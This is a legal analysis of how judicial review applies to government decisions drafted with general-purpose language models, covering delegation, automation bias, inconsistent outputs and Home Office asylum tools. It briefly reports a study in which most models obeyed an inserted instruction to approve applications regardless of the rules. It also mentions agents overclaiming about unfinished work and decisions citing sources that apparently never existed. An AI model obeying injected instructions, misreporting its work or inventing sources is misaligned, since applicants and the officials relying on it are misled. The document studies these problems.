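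This rules out giving a general-purpose model a disabled person's file and asking it what support would be reasonable, because the model would be applying criteria that nobody had written down. The agency might still use such a model to establish whether a listed circumstance exists, for instance by reading an invoice to identify the item. According to the memorandum, the agency generally needs no statutory authority for a program that only assists a human decision-maker, including by recommending an outcome. The decision tree therefore does not constrain a model that drafts a recommendation for an official to approve.

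Critics wanted tighter limits. An article from UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, argued that automating discretionary decisions is more dangerous because they have no single right answer, and that the law did not specify the content of the guidance for the programs. Parliament did strengthen the publicity requirements through an amendment, described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026), that requires the agency to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start. The later Senate changes, summarised in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), dealt with fraud, debts and support rather than automation.

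A general law on automated decisions has been under discussion since the Robodebt scandal, in which the government used an automated system to demand welfare debts unlawfully. A royal commission recommended a legal framework in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework in July 2026.

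Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require human oversight and a power to override the system in high-risk decisions, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Australian bills. The bill was still before parliament that month, and bills without government backing rarely pass.

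### German and French limits on full automation

Under Germany's general rule, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (in force since 2017), an authority may fully automate an individual decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it may choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. It has a margin of assessment when courts largely accept its judgement on whether a condition is met, as with marks in a state examination. Separate, looser rules for tax and social security allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

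Section 35a restricts which decisions can be automated, but not which software can make them. A German authority must ban a trader from business if the facts show that he is "unreliable" and the ban is necessary to protect the public. Applying that test takes judgement, but German courts review the result in full and do not allow the authority a margin of assessment. Section 35a would therefore not stop a legislature from letting a language model make that decision, even though nobody could write the decision tree that Australia requires. The section also does not apply if an official makes the decision with a model's help. It does not define how much the official must do, so an applicant could argue that a decision she signed without reading was still entirely automatic.

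French law is more specific about the technology. In 2018 the French parliament widened the scope for administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm. Opponents asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, to strike the change down. The Council upheld the change in decision 2018-765 DC because of its safeguards. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If the person complains, the authority must reconsider without relying on the algorithm alone. It may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if the processing involves sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

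The Council added that the authority must have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain clearly and in detail how it was applied to the person concerned. It therefore prohibited authorities from basing an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

The prohibition, read literally, does not cover most general-purpose models, because they do not revise themselves and change only when the supplier replaces them. But some products store notes from earlier sessions and feed them into later ones, and some AI agents can rewrite their own standing instructions. If notes from one applicant's case alter how the software handles the next, the system comes much closer to what the Council prohibited.

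The Council's reasoning extends beyond its literal words. It wanted the authority to control the rules, and an authority that lets a supplier replace the model without testing the new one has not validated the model it is using. The authority could avoid this by keeping to a fixed version and testing any replacement before adopting it.

The duty to explain is the harder obstacle because it applies even to a model that never changes. An authority can disclose its prompt, the documents it supplied and the name of the model, but nobody can yet explain in detail how the model got from those to a refusal. A court might accept that disclosure as enough. If it applied the Council's words strictly, however, an authority could not base a decision solely on a general-purpose model, even a fixed one that falls outside the ban on self-revising algorithms.

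### When an official signs

Most uses of general-purpose models involve an official who at least formally approves the result, so the limits on full automation do not resolve these cases. A court then has to decide whether the official made the decision or only signed it.

English judges developed the relevant principles in cases about human advisers. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a local authority allowed a cinema to show only films that the film industry's censors had passed, and the court held that it had wrongly handed its power to a private body. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official may take advice, and even follow it every time, as long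 as the adviser does not dictate the result.

Sales adapted these cases to software. He suggested that an automated system could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show that her oversight was meaningful rather than token, that she had the authority and competence to change the result, and that she considered all the relevant data. An official who has read only a model's summary of the file will find the last condition hard to meet.

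American law starts from the same idea but makes it harder to prove a breach. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and analyse it first. When the case returned in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the official about his mental processes. Courts now generally presume that an official did her job properly unless the claimant makes a strong showing of bad faith. An applicant who merely suspects that nobody read her file will struggle to overcome that presumption.

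Workload can be good evidence of whether an official really decided. An official who approves 200 drafts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day averages two minutes and fifteen seconds on each, which is not long enough to read a substantial file. Rules on who can change the result also matter. In Australia's aged-care system, an algorithm sets the level of support, and Aged Care Guide reported that clinical assessors could not depart from its result even when they disagreed. The minister denied that computers alone were setting support levels and said that the system contained no AI. Under Sales's test, the assessors were still not deciding, because they had no authority to change the outcome. Whether that is unlawful depends on the legislation, which may make the algorithm's result binding.

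In July 2026, before any court had resolved the problem, the Australian Senate passed a bill to restore the assessors' power to override the algorithm, according to AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. The government opposed the bill but promised a way to review decisions in extenuating circumstances.

Data-protection law has its own test of whether human involvement was meaningful, which can give an applicant a separate argument.

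### How often people correct a model's mistakes

These tests assume that a person with the time and authority to correct a model will often do so. Psychologists doubted this long before ChatGPT, and call the tendency to trust a computer too much automation bias. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes a review of 74 papers, mostly from fields such as aviation and medicine, that found the effect fairly robust. But in three Dutch experiments with 2,854 people, including civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. Those experiments took place in 2020 and 2021 and used only numerical scores, which do not persuade the way a fluent paragraph can.

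More recent experiments have tested AI advice directly. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with ChatGPT suggestions they were free to ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the doctors who received unaltered suggestions. The trial was small, but its participants were professionals working in their own field.

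Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, at the University of Pennsylvania, published three larger experiments in 2026, with 1,372 participants. Participants solved short puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by 15 when it was wrong. People who consulted it and got a wrong answer overruled it only about a fifth of the time. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved their results but did not remove the effect.

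In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment that came closer to official work. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

None of these participants was deciding a visa or benefits claim, and the first two experiments used far more wrong advice than a good model would give. These differences could bias the results in either direction. Officials who know their field may catch errors that would fool someone solving a puzzle, but people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. If a model is wrong in five cases in a hundred and the officials reviewing its output catch a fifth of the errors, they still issue four wrong decisions.

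An applicant cannot win just by citing such figures. The rule against delegation requires the official to make up her own mind, which she can do and still be wrong. The experiments are more useful against an authority whose only evidence of meaningful oversight is that a person approved every decision. The authority would have a stronger case if it showed that it asks officials to record their own view before they see the model's output, or that it plants known errors to find out how many they catch. Kazim and Tomlinson thought that existing grounds of review could cover automation bias, but noted in 2023 that courts had not yet applied them to it.

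### Why the supplier is not the defendant

The company behind a model may have influenced a decision more than the official who signed it, particularly through standing instructions that officials may never see. Even so, an applicant cannot normally bring judicial review against the company.

In England judicial review covers the exercise of public functions. In the *Datafin* case of 1987, the Court of Appeal extended it to a private panel that regulated company takeovers, because the panel performed a public role with the government's backing. A company that sells software to a government department is much less likely to count as a public body, because it doesn't regulate anyone or decide applications. Even a company deeply involved in a public scheme may not be subject to review. In the *Holmcroft* case of 2018, the Court of Appeal refused to review the accountancy firm KPMG, which had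 assessed a bank's compensation offers under a scheme required by the financial regulator.

Other countries reach similar results in different ways. The US Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies. In Germany, a private company can issue binding administrative decisions only if the law has given it public power, and a contract to supply software does not give it that power.

The applicant must therefore sue the authority, which usually helps her. She need not prove which of the supplier's choices caused the error, and the authority cannot defend itself by blaming the product. If the authority left the decision to the product, *Ellis v Dubowski* suggests that it unlawfully delegated its power. But a court can quash only the authority's decision. It cannot order the supplier to repair the model, and other public bodies may keep using it.

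## Discretion, consistency and answers that vary from run to run

An official who makes every decision herself can still act unlawfully if she fetters her discretion by sticking too rigidly to a policy. Judges developed this rule for officials who were too consistent, and it works well against software that follows fixed rules. General-purpose models are more often too inconsistent, because their answers can vary from run to run.

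### Policies, exceptions and fixed rules

The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The ministry had discretion to make grants towards industrial equipment, and its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but each cost about £20, so the ministry refused a grant. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the refusal. It held that a department handling a great many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it will still listen to anyone with something new to say. The ministry's officials had listened to British Oxygen and had not changed their minds. In *Crédit foncier de France* (1970), France's Council of State similarly allowed an authority to follow general guidelines if it departs from them when an applicant's circumstances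 justify it.

Suppose the ministry had instead put its £25 limit into an online form that rejected every cheaper item and gave applicants nowhere to explain themselves. The policy would be the same, but the refusals would be unlawful because nobody would consider what applicants had to say. The ministry could solve the problem by having an official read unusual applications and letting her override the form. Sales thought the rule might lead authorities to use AI only as an aid, for example to flag cases for closer attention. He pointed out that someone may always have relevant circumstances that a system was not trained for.

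A general-purpose model can at least process a letter that nobody foresaw, but the prompt partly determines whether the letter makes any difference. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models on decisions with explicit rules, and seven complied with an inserted instruction to approve the application regardless. A prompt that told a model to refuse every item under £25, whatever the applicant wrote, would probably fetter the ministry's discretion as effectively as the online form.

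Chun and Elkins's main finding was that emotional stories hardly affected the models' decisions. In one scenario, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672 and the rule required 680. A vivid account of hardship made almost no difference to decisions like this one, even when the prompt did not tell the model to ignore it. In five immigration scenarios, such stories changed the results by 0.8 percentage points. This better supports a public body arguing that models are consistent than an applicant arguing that models disregard personal circumstances, because Chun and Elkins deliberately wrote stories that had no bearing on the rule. The experiment did not test how well a model weighs hardship when it is relevant, as it often is when an official has discretion.

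### When a standing prompt is a policy

A department may write one prompt for every caseworker to use. An instruction in that prompt to treat a six-month gap in an asylum seeker's account as a reason for doubt works much like a policy, although applicants have probably never seen it.

In *Lumba* (2011), the Home Office had told the public that it would normally release foreign prisoners while it arranged their deportation, but its staff followed an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. The Supreme Court held this unlawful. A public body must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, and it must publish what people need to know to make informed representations before it decides. An applicant who knew about the six-month rule could have explained the gap, so there is a good argument that the department had to publish it.

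Many prompts would not meet that description. An applicant would learn nothing that would help her case from an instruction to summarise a file in 300 words, whereas the question put to ChatGPT about the humanities grants set the test that each grant had to pass. A department might also object that publishing its prompts would help dishonest applicants. It could address both concerns by publishing the substance of any criteria but not the exact wording of its prompts.

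A department may also have no fixed prompt to publish. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warned that the prompts behind the Home Office's asylum tools are not guaranteed to stay the same from case to case. If caseworkers write their own prompts, an applicant will struggle to show that the department had a policy at all.

Where there is a standing prompt, *Mandalia* (2015) may be more useful to an applicant than *Lumba*. Mr Mandalia applied for a student visa and had to show that he had held enough money for 28 days, but his bank statement covered only 22. Caseworkers had an internal instruction to ask for missing statements in such cases. His caseworker refused him without asking, and the Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful, even though Mr Mandalia had not known about the instruction at the time.

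A department might put the instruction to ask for missing statements in a prompt, but models do not always follow their instructions. If the model recommends refusal without asking for the statements and the caseworker agrees, she has departed from the department's policy just as Mr Mandalia's caseworker did. The applicant only has to show that the department had a policy and did not apply it to her, not that the model was biased or badly designed.

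### How much the answers vary

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put each of 500 legal questions to three models 20 times, with the temperature at zero to minimise randomness. The questions came from US appeals on which the judges had split two to one. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in the weight they gave to each argument. The percentages probably overstate how much a current model would vary on a routine file, because the questions had divided experienced judges and all three models are now old.

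Tests on other kinds of judgement suggest that newer models still vary in their answers, though less often. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had been honest about work they had left unfinished. It judged each of 774 items eight times and gave the same verdict every time on 91.1 per cent of them. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each of 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times at a temperature of zero, and its verdicts varied on 10 of the pairs. Lowering the temperature does help. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports that it cut one model's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent, but another's only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent.

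The reasoning can vary even more than the result. National Law Review reported on a study that ran each legal task 1,000 times. On complex tasks, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, was consistent in both outcome and reasoning only 57 per cent of the time. Requiring both to match is a strict test, but it is relevant to judicial review, where the reasoning matters as well as the outcome.

The experiment closest to a benefits decision used real records of homeless households in St Louis. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two small models compare pairs of households and decide which needed housing more urgently. They turned each model's answers into a ranking, then repeated the exercise. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, a model's two rankings scored between 0.03 and 0.48. Each round used a random selection of pairs, which may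 explain part of the difference. Larger models were much more consistent on a simpler task, mostly giving the same answer when asked ten times to choose between the same two households.

Wording, including the applicant's own, can also change an AI system's decision. For *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI rewrite 1,000 complaints about American financial firms in 36 styles each, with the facts meant to stay the same. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each version deserved. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time, depending on the system. With GPT-5-mini, at least one of the 36 styles produced a different decision about money for 22.9 per cent of complaints. Some of the rewrites accidentally altered a fact, but leaving those out made little difference to the results. When GPT-4o-mini decided identical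 texts again later, its decisions matched the earlier ones 97.2 per cent of the time.

The wording of officials' prompts has a similar effect. Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, asked 21 models, using 30 prompts, whether the Danish appeals board had found each asylum seeker credible. This is easier than deciding a claim, since the board had already written its decision, but the best 15 combinations of model and prompt all gave the correct answer in only 144 of 200 cases. Rewording the prompt changed individual answers more than switching models did. Whenever more than a quarter of the combinations got a case wrong, at least one of the two human experts had been less than fully confident. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models on four non-legal tasks and found that rewording an instruction reduced agreement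 on all of them by more than repeating the same instruction did. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal terms changed with the wording of the question, though it cites other work in which GPT-5 was relatively robust in its reasoning mode.

Direct evidence about what happens when a supplier replaces a model is scarcer. In the experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed on the winner 79 per cent of the time, and each agreed with Gemini 1.5 only 70 to 72 per cent of the time. Those are rival products rather than successive versions, and the questions were hard. Answers may also vary when the model stays the same. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that one model, given the same prompts on two hosting services, reached the same verdict in only 217 of 279 cases. A department could therefore change some of its decisions just by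 moving its model to another hosting service.

### Two identical applicants

Suppose two people submit identical files, and the model recommends refusal in 70 per cent of runs on that file. The official runs it once for each person. If the runs are independent, there is a 49 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7) that it recommends refusing both applications and a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that it recommends granting both. The remaining 42 per cent is the chance that it recommends granting one and refusing the other.

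The general formula for the chance that two identical files get different recommendations is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs that recommend refusal. The chance is highest, at 50 per cent, when the runs are evenly split, and falls to 9.5 per cent when 95 per cent of them agree. A model can look very consistent overall and still treat some people almost at random. If one file in ten is as close as this one and all the others come out the same way every time, only 4.2 per cent of identical pairs across the whole caseload would get different recommendations.

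A department could run each file five times and take the majority answer, which would reduce the 42 per cent to about 27. Voting may do less to correct for differences in wording. When Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and took a majority vote, GPT-4o-mini's rate of conflicting decisions fell only from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. A better approach, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest, is to send cases on which the models disagree to a human expert. That would also help a department answer a claim of fettering, since the hard cases would get individual attention.

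Officials can also abuse repeated runs. If a model recommends refusal in only 30 per cent of runs, an official who wants to refuse has a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one such recommendation in three attempts. An applicant who could prove that the official had kept the recommendation to refuse and discarded the others would have a strong argument that the official had decided in advance.

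### Whether unequal treatment is unlawful

In English law, a refused applicant cannot win a challenge merely by showing that someone with an identical case succeeded. In *Gallaher* (2018), the competition authority had fined several companies over tobacco prices. It mistakenly assured one company that it would benefit if others won their appeals, and later repaid that company's fine. Two companies without such an assurance asked for the same treatment, and the Supreme Court held that the authority did not have to repeat its mistake. Equal treatment is generally desirable, but English administrative law does not recognise it as a separate principle. Inconsistency matters mainly as evidence that a decision was irrational.

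An applicant in the 42 per cent would therefore have to argue that no reasonable authority could treat the two cases differently. The authority would reply that the case was close and either result was reasonable. That is a good answer if the official read both files and can say why she was persuaded in only one case, but a poor one if she would have signed whichever draft appeared, because then only chance explains the difference. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who lost his post after he tossed a coin to resolve a child custody case. Unlike a coin toss, a model's output is related to the facts, but in a close case the choice between outcomes may be just as random.

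So the better arguments in English law are usually that the department did not follow its own policy, as in *Mandalia*, or that the official never exercised her discretion. Discrimination law might help if the variation follows a protected characteristic, but purely random variation does not disadvantage any particular group. Age is a protected characteristic in UK law, and Priest found that complaints written in an older person's style did slightly better, but every gap in the rate of monetary awards was under half a percentage point.

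Other common-law countries give inconsistency somewhat more weight. American courts expect an agency to explain why it treated similar parties differently. Since *Vavilov* (2019), Canadian decision-makers have had to justify departures from their long-standing practice.

The applicant's position is stronger in Germany, where Article 3(1) of the Basic Law guarantees equality before the law. A German authority with an established practice for using its discretion must treat the next comparable applicant the same way unless it has an objective reason not to, and random variation in an AI system's output would hardly count as one. Article 20 of the EU Charter also guarantees equality, and it binds national authorities when they apply EU law, as most member states do in asylum cases.

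The right to equal treatment has limits there too. Nobody can demand that an authority repeat an unlawful favour, and an authority may deliberately change its practice. A German authority might therefore argue that the grant was a mistake and the refusal was correct. If the official had discretion, both results could be lawful, but the authority would still need a reason for the difference. If she had no discretion, only one answer was right, and the court can decide which without considering the other applicant.

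### The comparison with human officials

Public bodies can reply that their officials disagreed with each other long before they had language models. The most striking figures come from American asylum courts, and Auerbach and Sobel (2026) set them out and then criticise them in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*. A study called *Refugee Roulette* found that Los Angeles judges granted asylum to between 9 and 81 per cent of Chinese applicants, depending on the judge. A later government report found a range of 22.9 to 83.3 per cent among judges in New York.

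Auerbach and Sobel argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. The judges did not all serve in the same years, and some may have received more cases of a particular type, such as those involving children. Grant rates also do not show whether judges would disagree about the same person. Two judges who each grant half their cases might agree on all of them or on none. When the researchers compared judges only with colleagues who could have received the same cases, they found limited disparity and "substantial potential agreement". The same caution applies to software, since two models that refuse equal numbers of people may be refusing different people.

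More direct comparisons of people and models have mixed results. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that people disagreed with each other much more than models did on legal tasks. But in the Danish study, the two human experts differed on only 4 of 200 cases, and agreed with each other more closely than similarly accurate combinations of model and prompt did. Those experts had written the guidelines together, which suggests that clear guidance can make people very consistent. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* says that human judgement is naturally noisy, but that models often react more sharply than people to small changes in a situation.

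Comparing how consistently officials decide the same files with and without a model helps a public body most when someone challenges its decision to adopt the model at all. If the body can show that officials agree with each other more often when they use the model, it will be hard to call the system irrational. Figures for the model alone would be weaker evidence, because officials may correct its answers or follow them too readily.

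It helps much less against one applicant's claim, because a department that ignored its own policy cannot defend itself by showing that its staff used to ignore it more often. When two officials disagree, each can give a reason that a court can examine. Legislators accept some disagreement of that kind when they give people discretion, but it isn't clear that they have accepted one official reaching opposite results on identical files because her software produced different drafts.

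Variation is also much easier to measure in a model than in an official, who cannot be made to forget a file and decide it again. A department can run a few hundred old files through a model ten times each before it relies on the results. A department that has not done this will find it hard to persuade a court that its model is more consistent than its staff.

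## Relevant facts, errors and the duty to check the tool

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, for example because its summaries regularly leave out one kind of fact. If a decision is based on missing or mistaken facts, English courts can set it aside on three linked grounds: the official ignored something relevant (or relied on something irrelevant), made a material error of fact, or breached the *Tameside* duty to inquire.

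### The three tests and their thresholds

Statutes rarely list everything an official must consider or ignore, so most matters are neither required nor forbidden considerations. In a 2020 case about Heathrow airport's third runway, the Supreme Court confirmed that an official may generally choose whether to consider such a matter. Leaving it out is unlawful only if it was so obviously material that no rational official would have done so. The official also decides how much weight to give the matters she considers, within the limits of rationality.

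Officials relied on other people's summaries long before AI. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a mining company had written to the Australian government about the harm that a proposed grant of land to Aboriginal owners would do to its uranium interests. Civil servants left this out of their briefing to the minister. The High Court of Australia held that he had failed to consider something he was bound to consider, even though he knew nothing about it. In 2005 the English Court of Appeal also rejected the idea that a minister is legally presumed to know whatever his civil servants know. It would be odd to treat an official as knowing whatever a model had processed. Three barristers advised in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) that the human decision-maker must properly consider a matter, even if an AI tool has already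 taken it into account.

The Court of Appeal set four conditions for challenging a decision for an error of fact in *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), an asylum case. The official must have been mistaken about an existing fact, which can include whether evidence on some point was available. The true position must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable. Neither the claimant nor her lawyers can have been responsible for the mistake. The mistake must have played a material part in the reasoning, though it need not have been decisive.

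The duty to inquire comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, recounts how a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which left it little time to select pupils. The education secretary thought this unreasonable, partly because teachers had threatened not to help, and ordered the council to return to the earlier plan. He lost because he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers. An official must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

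Courts rarely find a breach of this duty. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, distant relatives of King Richard III wanted the government to consult more widely before his reburial. The court held that the public body decides what inquiries to make, and that a claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. Showing that further inquiries would have been sensible is not enough.

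Other countries divide these questions differently. American courts set aside a decision if the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. France's Council of State has checked the accuracy of the facts behind decisions since *Camino* (1916), when it annulled a mayor's removal from office because the accusations against him were untrue. German courts establish the facts themselves and decide asylum cases on the facts at the time of the hearing. An omission from an official's summary therefore does little harm if the applicant tells the court what is missing.

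### The Home Office's two asylum tools

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, gives its caseworkers two tools built on a general-purpose model. One summarises applicants' interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other is a chat-style search tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the countries people have fled. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that all asylum caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summarising tool since April 2026. It identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and has since superseded several times. Illingworth (2026) notes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that no published government document names the model.

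The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots of both tools. Technical specialists read every interview summary before caseworkers saw it, and withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers who had the remaining summaries took an average of 23 minutes less to review transcripts than a comparison group. The search tool saved 37 minutes a case. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found that about the same proportion met the department's standard with the tools as without them.

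These results are weaker evidence than they appear, both for and against the tools. Specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, so the pilot could not show what happens to a decision when a caseworker receives one. Critics cite the 5 per cent of users who were not confident in the search tool's accuracy, but only 39 people answered that survey, so the figure was two people. The 23 per cent who were not fully confident in the interview summaries were about six people out of 26.

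Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 interview summaries from live use between April and July 2026, and 22 per cent failed. Reviewers rechecked 56 of the summaries and failed 30, or 15 per cent of the original sample. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, although the reviewers may have applied a different standard.

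Open Rights Group stressed that the 203 summaries were only about 0.3 per cent of the estimated 70,000 cases processed in those months. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends much more on the number of summaries checked than on the percentage. If the department chose the 203 at random, the true rate of initial failure was probably between about 17 and 28 per cent. The low percentage matters more to individual applicants, because nearly all summaries now reach caseworkers unchecked. In the pilot, a specialist read every summary before a caseworker used it.

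The department's marking scheme may also miss the errors that matter most in law. According to a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request, quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if reviewers find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for that does not by itself fail the summary. A reviewer could still fail a summary with a serious omission by calling it unhelpful, but nobody can work out the rate of serious omissions from the published failure rate.

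Ministers have responded that the tools only assist caseworkers, who must still read all the evidence, and that a monthly check covers whether they do, but that check does not assess the summaries. In August 2026 the minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that the department had stopped testing the search tool. The department has ruled out an independent audit for now, saying the tools are still at an early stage. It has refused to publish the prompts because it says doing so could create a cyber-security risk, and has released its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out. Open Rights Group found the department's accounts of staff training and testing contradictory.

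Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* suggested that the barristers' opinion "opens the way to legal challenges", but nobody appears to have brought a judicial review of either tool by early December 2026. One likely reason is that the department does not tell applicants about the tools. Another is that most people refused asylum can appeal to a tribunal instead, although those whose claims the department has certified as clearly unfounded cannot.

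An earlier Home Office system, which sorted visa applications, did attract a challenge. Electronic Immigration Network's *JCWI and technology campaign group Foxglove launch legal challenge* reported that two campaign groups objected to its use of nationality as a criterion. The department scrapped the system in 2020, according to The Star's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* (2025), and no court ruled on it.

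### One omission from an interview summary

Suppose an applicant says at her interview that police came to her brother's house with a warrant for her arrest two weeks after she fled. The summary leaves this out. The caseworker reads only the summary, sees no sign that the authorities are still looking for the applicant, and refuses the claim for that reason.

The applicant's best ground is that the caseworker ignored something relevant. An asylum decision-maker must consider everything material, and a warrant is plainly material. Courts also examine asylum decisions unusually closely. The barristers who advised Open Rights Group say courts expect the reasons to show that the official properly considered every factor that might help the applicant. So she would not have to prove that the model left out the warrant, because the refusal letter and the transcript would show that the caseworker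 had not dealt with it.

Whether the applicant can also prove an error of fact depends on what the caseworker wrote in the letter. If the caseworker wrote that she never mentioned any police interest in her after she left, the transcript proves this wrong. If the caseworker wrote that the police are not looking for her, the department can reply that nobody knows whether the warrant is real, so the true position is not "uncontentious". Her lawyers should therefore describe the mistake as one about what evidence existed. The department could hardly blame her for it, because she may correct the record of her interview but never sees the summary.

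The duty to inquire adds less here because the department had already asked the right questions and recorded the answers, but the caseworker did not read them. A court could call that a failure to take reasonable steps, since the transcript was in the file, but the applicant would gain little from the extra argument.

If the caseworker also read the transcript, the applicant's case is much weaker. She would have known about the warrant and could lawfully have given it little weight for a rational reason, such as a contradiction elsewhere in the interview. Disbelieving the applicant would not be an error of fact, because it is a judgement about evidence. The barristers accepted that no issue of this kind arises if the official properly considers all the source material. The applicant could still win if the letter gave no sign that the caseworker had considered the warrant, since reading the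 transcript does not prove that she took the warrant into account.

It is hard to know how thoroughly caseworkers read the transcripts. Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes saved were reading time, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. But the saving was 32 per cent of the reviewing time, so caseworkers with a summary still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, which may be enough to read 50 pages. Some said the summary refreshed their memory of the case, so they may have saved time by not rereading the transcript. The department could help settle the question by recording which pages caseworkers open. It could also make checking easier by adding page references to the summaries, which its designers left out of the pilot version to keep the software simple.

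It is usually easier to prove that a cited source does not exist than to prove an omission. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* reports on a Moroccan woman who said her husband would kill her if she returned. Her refusal letter relied on a Home Office policy note on Morocco, dated July 2021, that apparently never existed. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that a Canadian Federal Court judge found that a nonexistent citation had undermined a decision to end a man's refugee status. In such cases, the applicant does not need to prove that AI invented the source, because the official relied on something that did not exist.

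In *MS (Professional conduct; AI generated documents) Bangladesh* (2025), the Upper Tribunal repeated a warning that lawyers who cite cases invented by AI can expect to be referred to their regulator. Caseworkers who make similar mistakes have no equivalent regulator, so the main sanction is that their department may lose the case.

### Whether the duty to inquire extends to the tool

Huq argues that where an AI system materially influences a decision, the authority must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system. This duty seems a natural extension of *Tameside*. An official who relies on a summary assumes it is accurate, and she has little basis for that assumption if nobody knows how often such summaries are wrong.

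Dutch law already contains a similar duty to check human advisers. Under article 3:9 of the General Administrative Law Act, an authority that bases a decision on an adviser's investigation must satisfy itself that the adviser investigated carefully. The article does not mention software, but its rationale applies at least as strongly to a model, because the authority cannot question a model about its work as it could a person.

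The main objection is that English courts leave so much to the authority. No court has required a department to measure how often its junior clerks make mistakes before a senior official may use their notes. A department could argue that it knows enough about a model if it has run a pilot, warned staff about errors and told them to read the original documents. The comparison with clerks is imperfect, because a manager can train a careless clerk and often learns which clerks to trust, while one faulty model may produce the same kind of error in thousands of files. But these differences do not prove that the department acted irrationally.

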